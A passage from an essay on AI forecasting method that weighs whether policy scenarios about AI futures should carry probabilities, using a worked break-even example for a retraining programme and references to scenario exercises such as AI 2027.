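The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there instead of about which was most probable. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes another use of scenarios that needs no probabilities. It argues that many policy proposals prove flawed when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. A story can expose such a flaw even if its events will almost certainly never happen. Probabilities can also hinder an exercise. When two people reran the scenario workshop for a student group, they dropped the part where participants estimated the chances of superintelligence and disaster in each other's scenarios, and thought the session was better for it.

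These are good reasons to leave probabilities out of a workshop or a stress test, but they are weaker for a projection that people will use to make plans. Suppose a retraining programme costs $10 billion and would save $60 billion if participation fell below 55%, but nothing otherwise. The programme is worth the money only if the chance of such a fall is above about 17%, so planners can't decide whether to fund it using scenarios without probabilities. The worked projection's 23.5% supports the programme, while the 12% under a freeze doesn't.

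Readers may also supply their own numbers when a projection leaves them out. Many people took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, although 2027 was only the year its authors thought most likely. The Centre for Future Generations had already judged probabilities when it discarded combinations it found implausible.

The objection holds for detailed stories, since the probability of a whole scenario would be tiny and nobody could defend a precise figure for it. Forecasters can instead put probabilities on the few broad paths and on the checkpoints, and use the stories to show what each path might be like.
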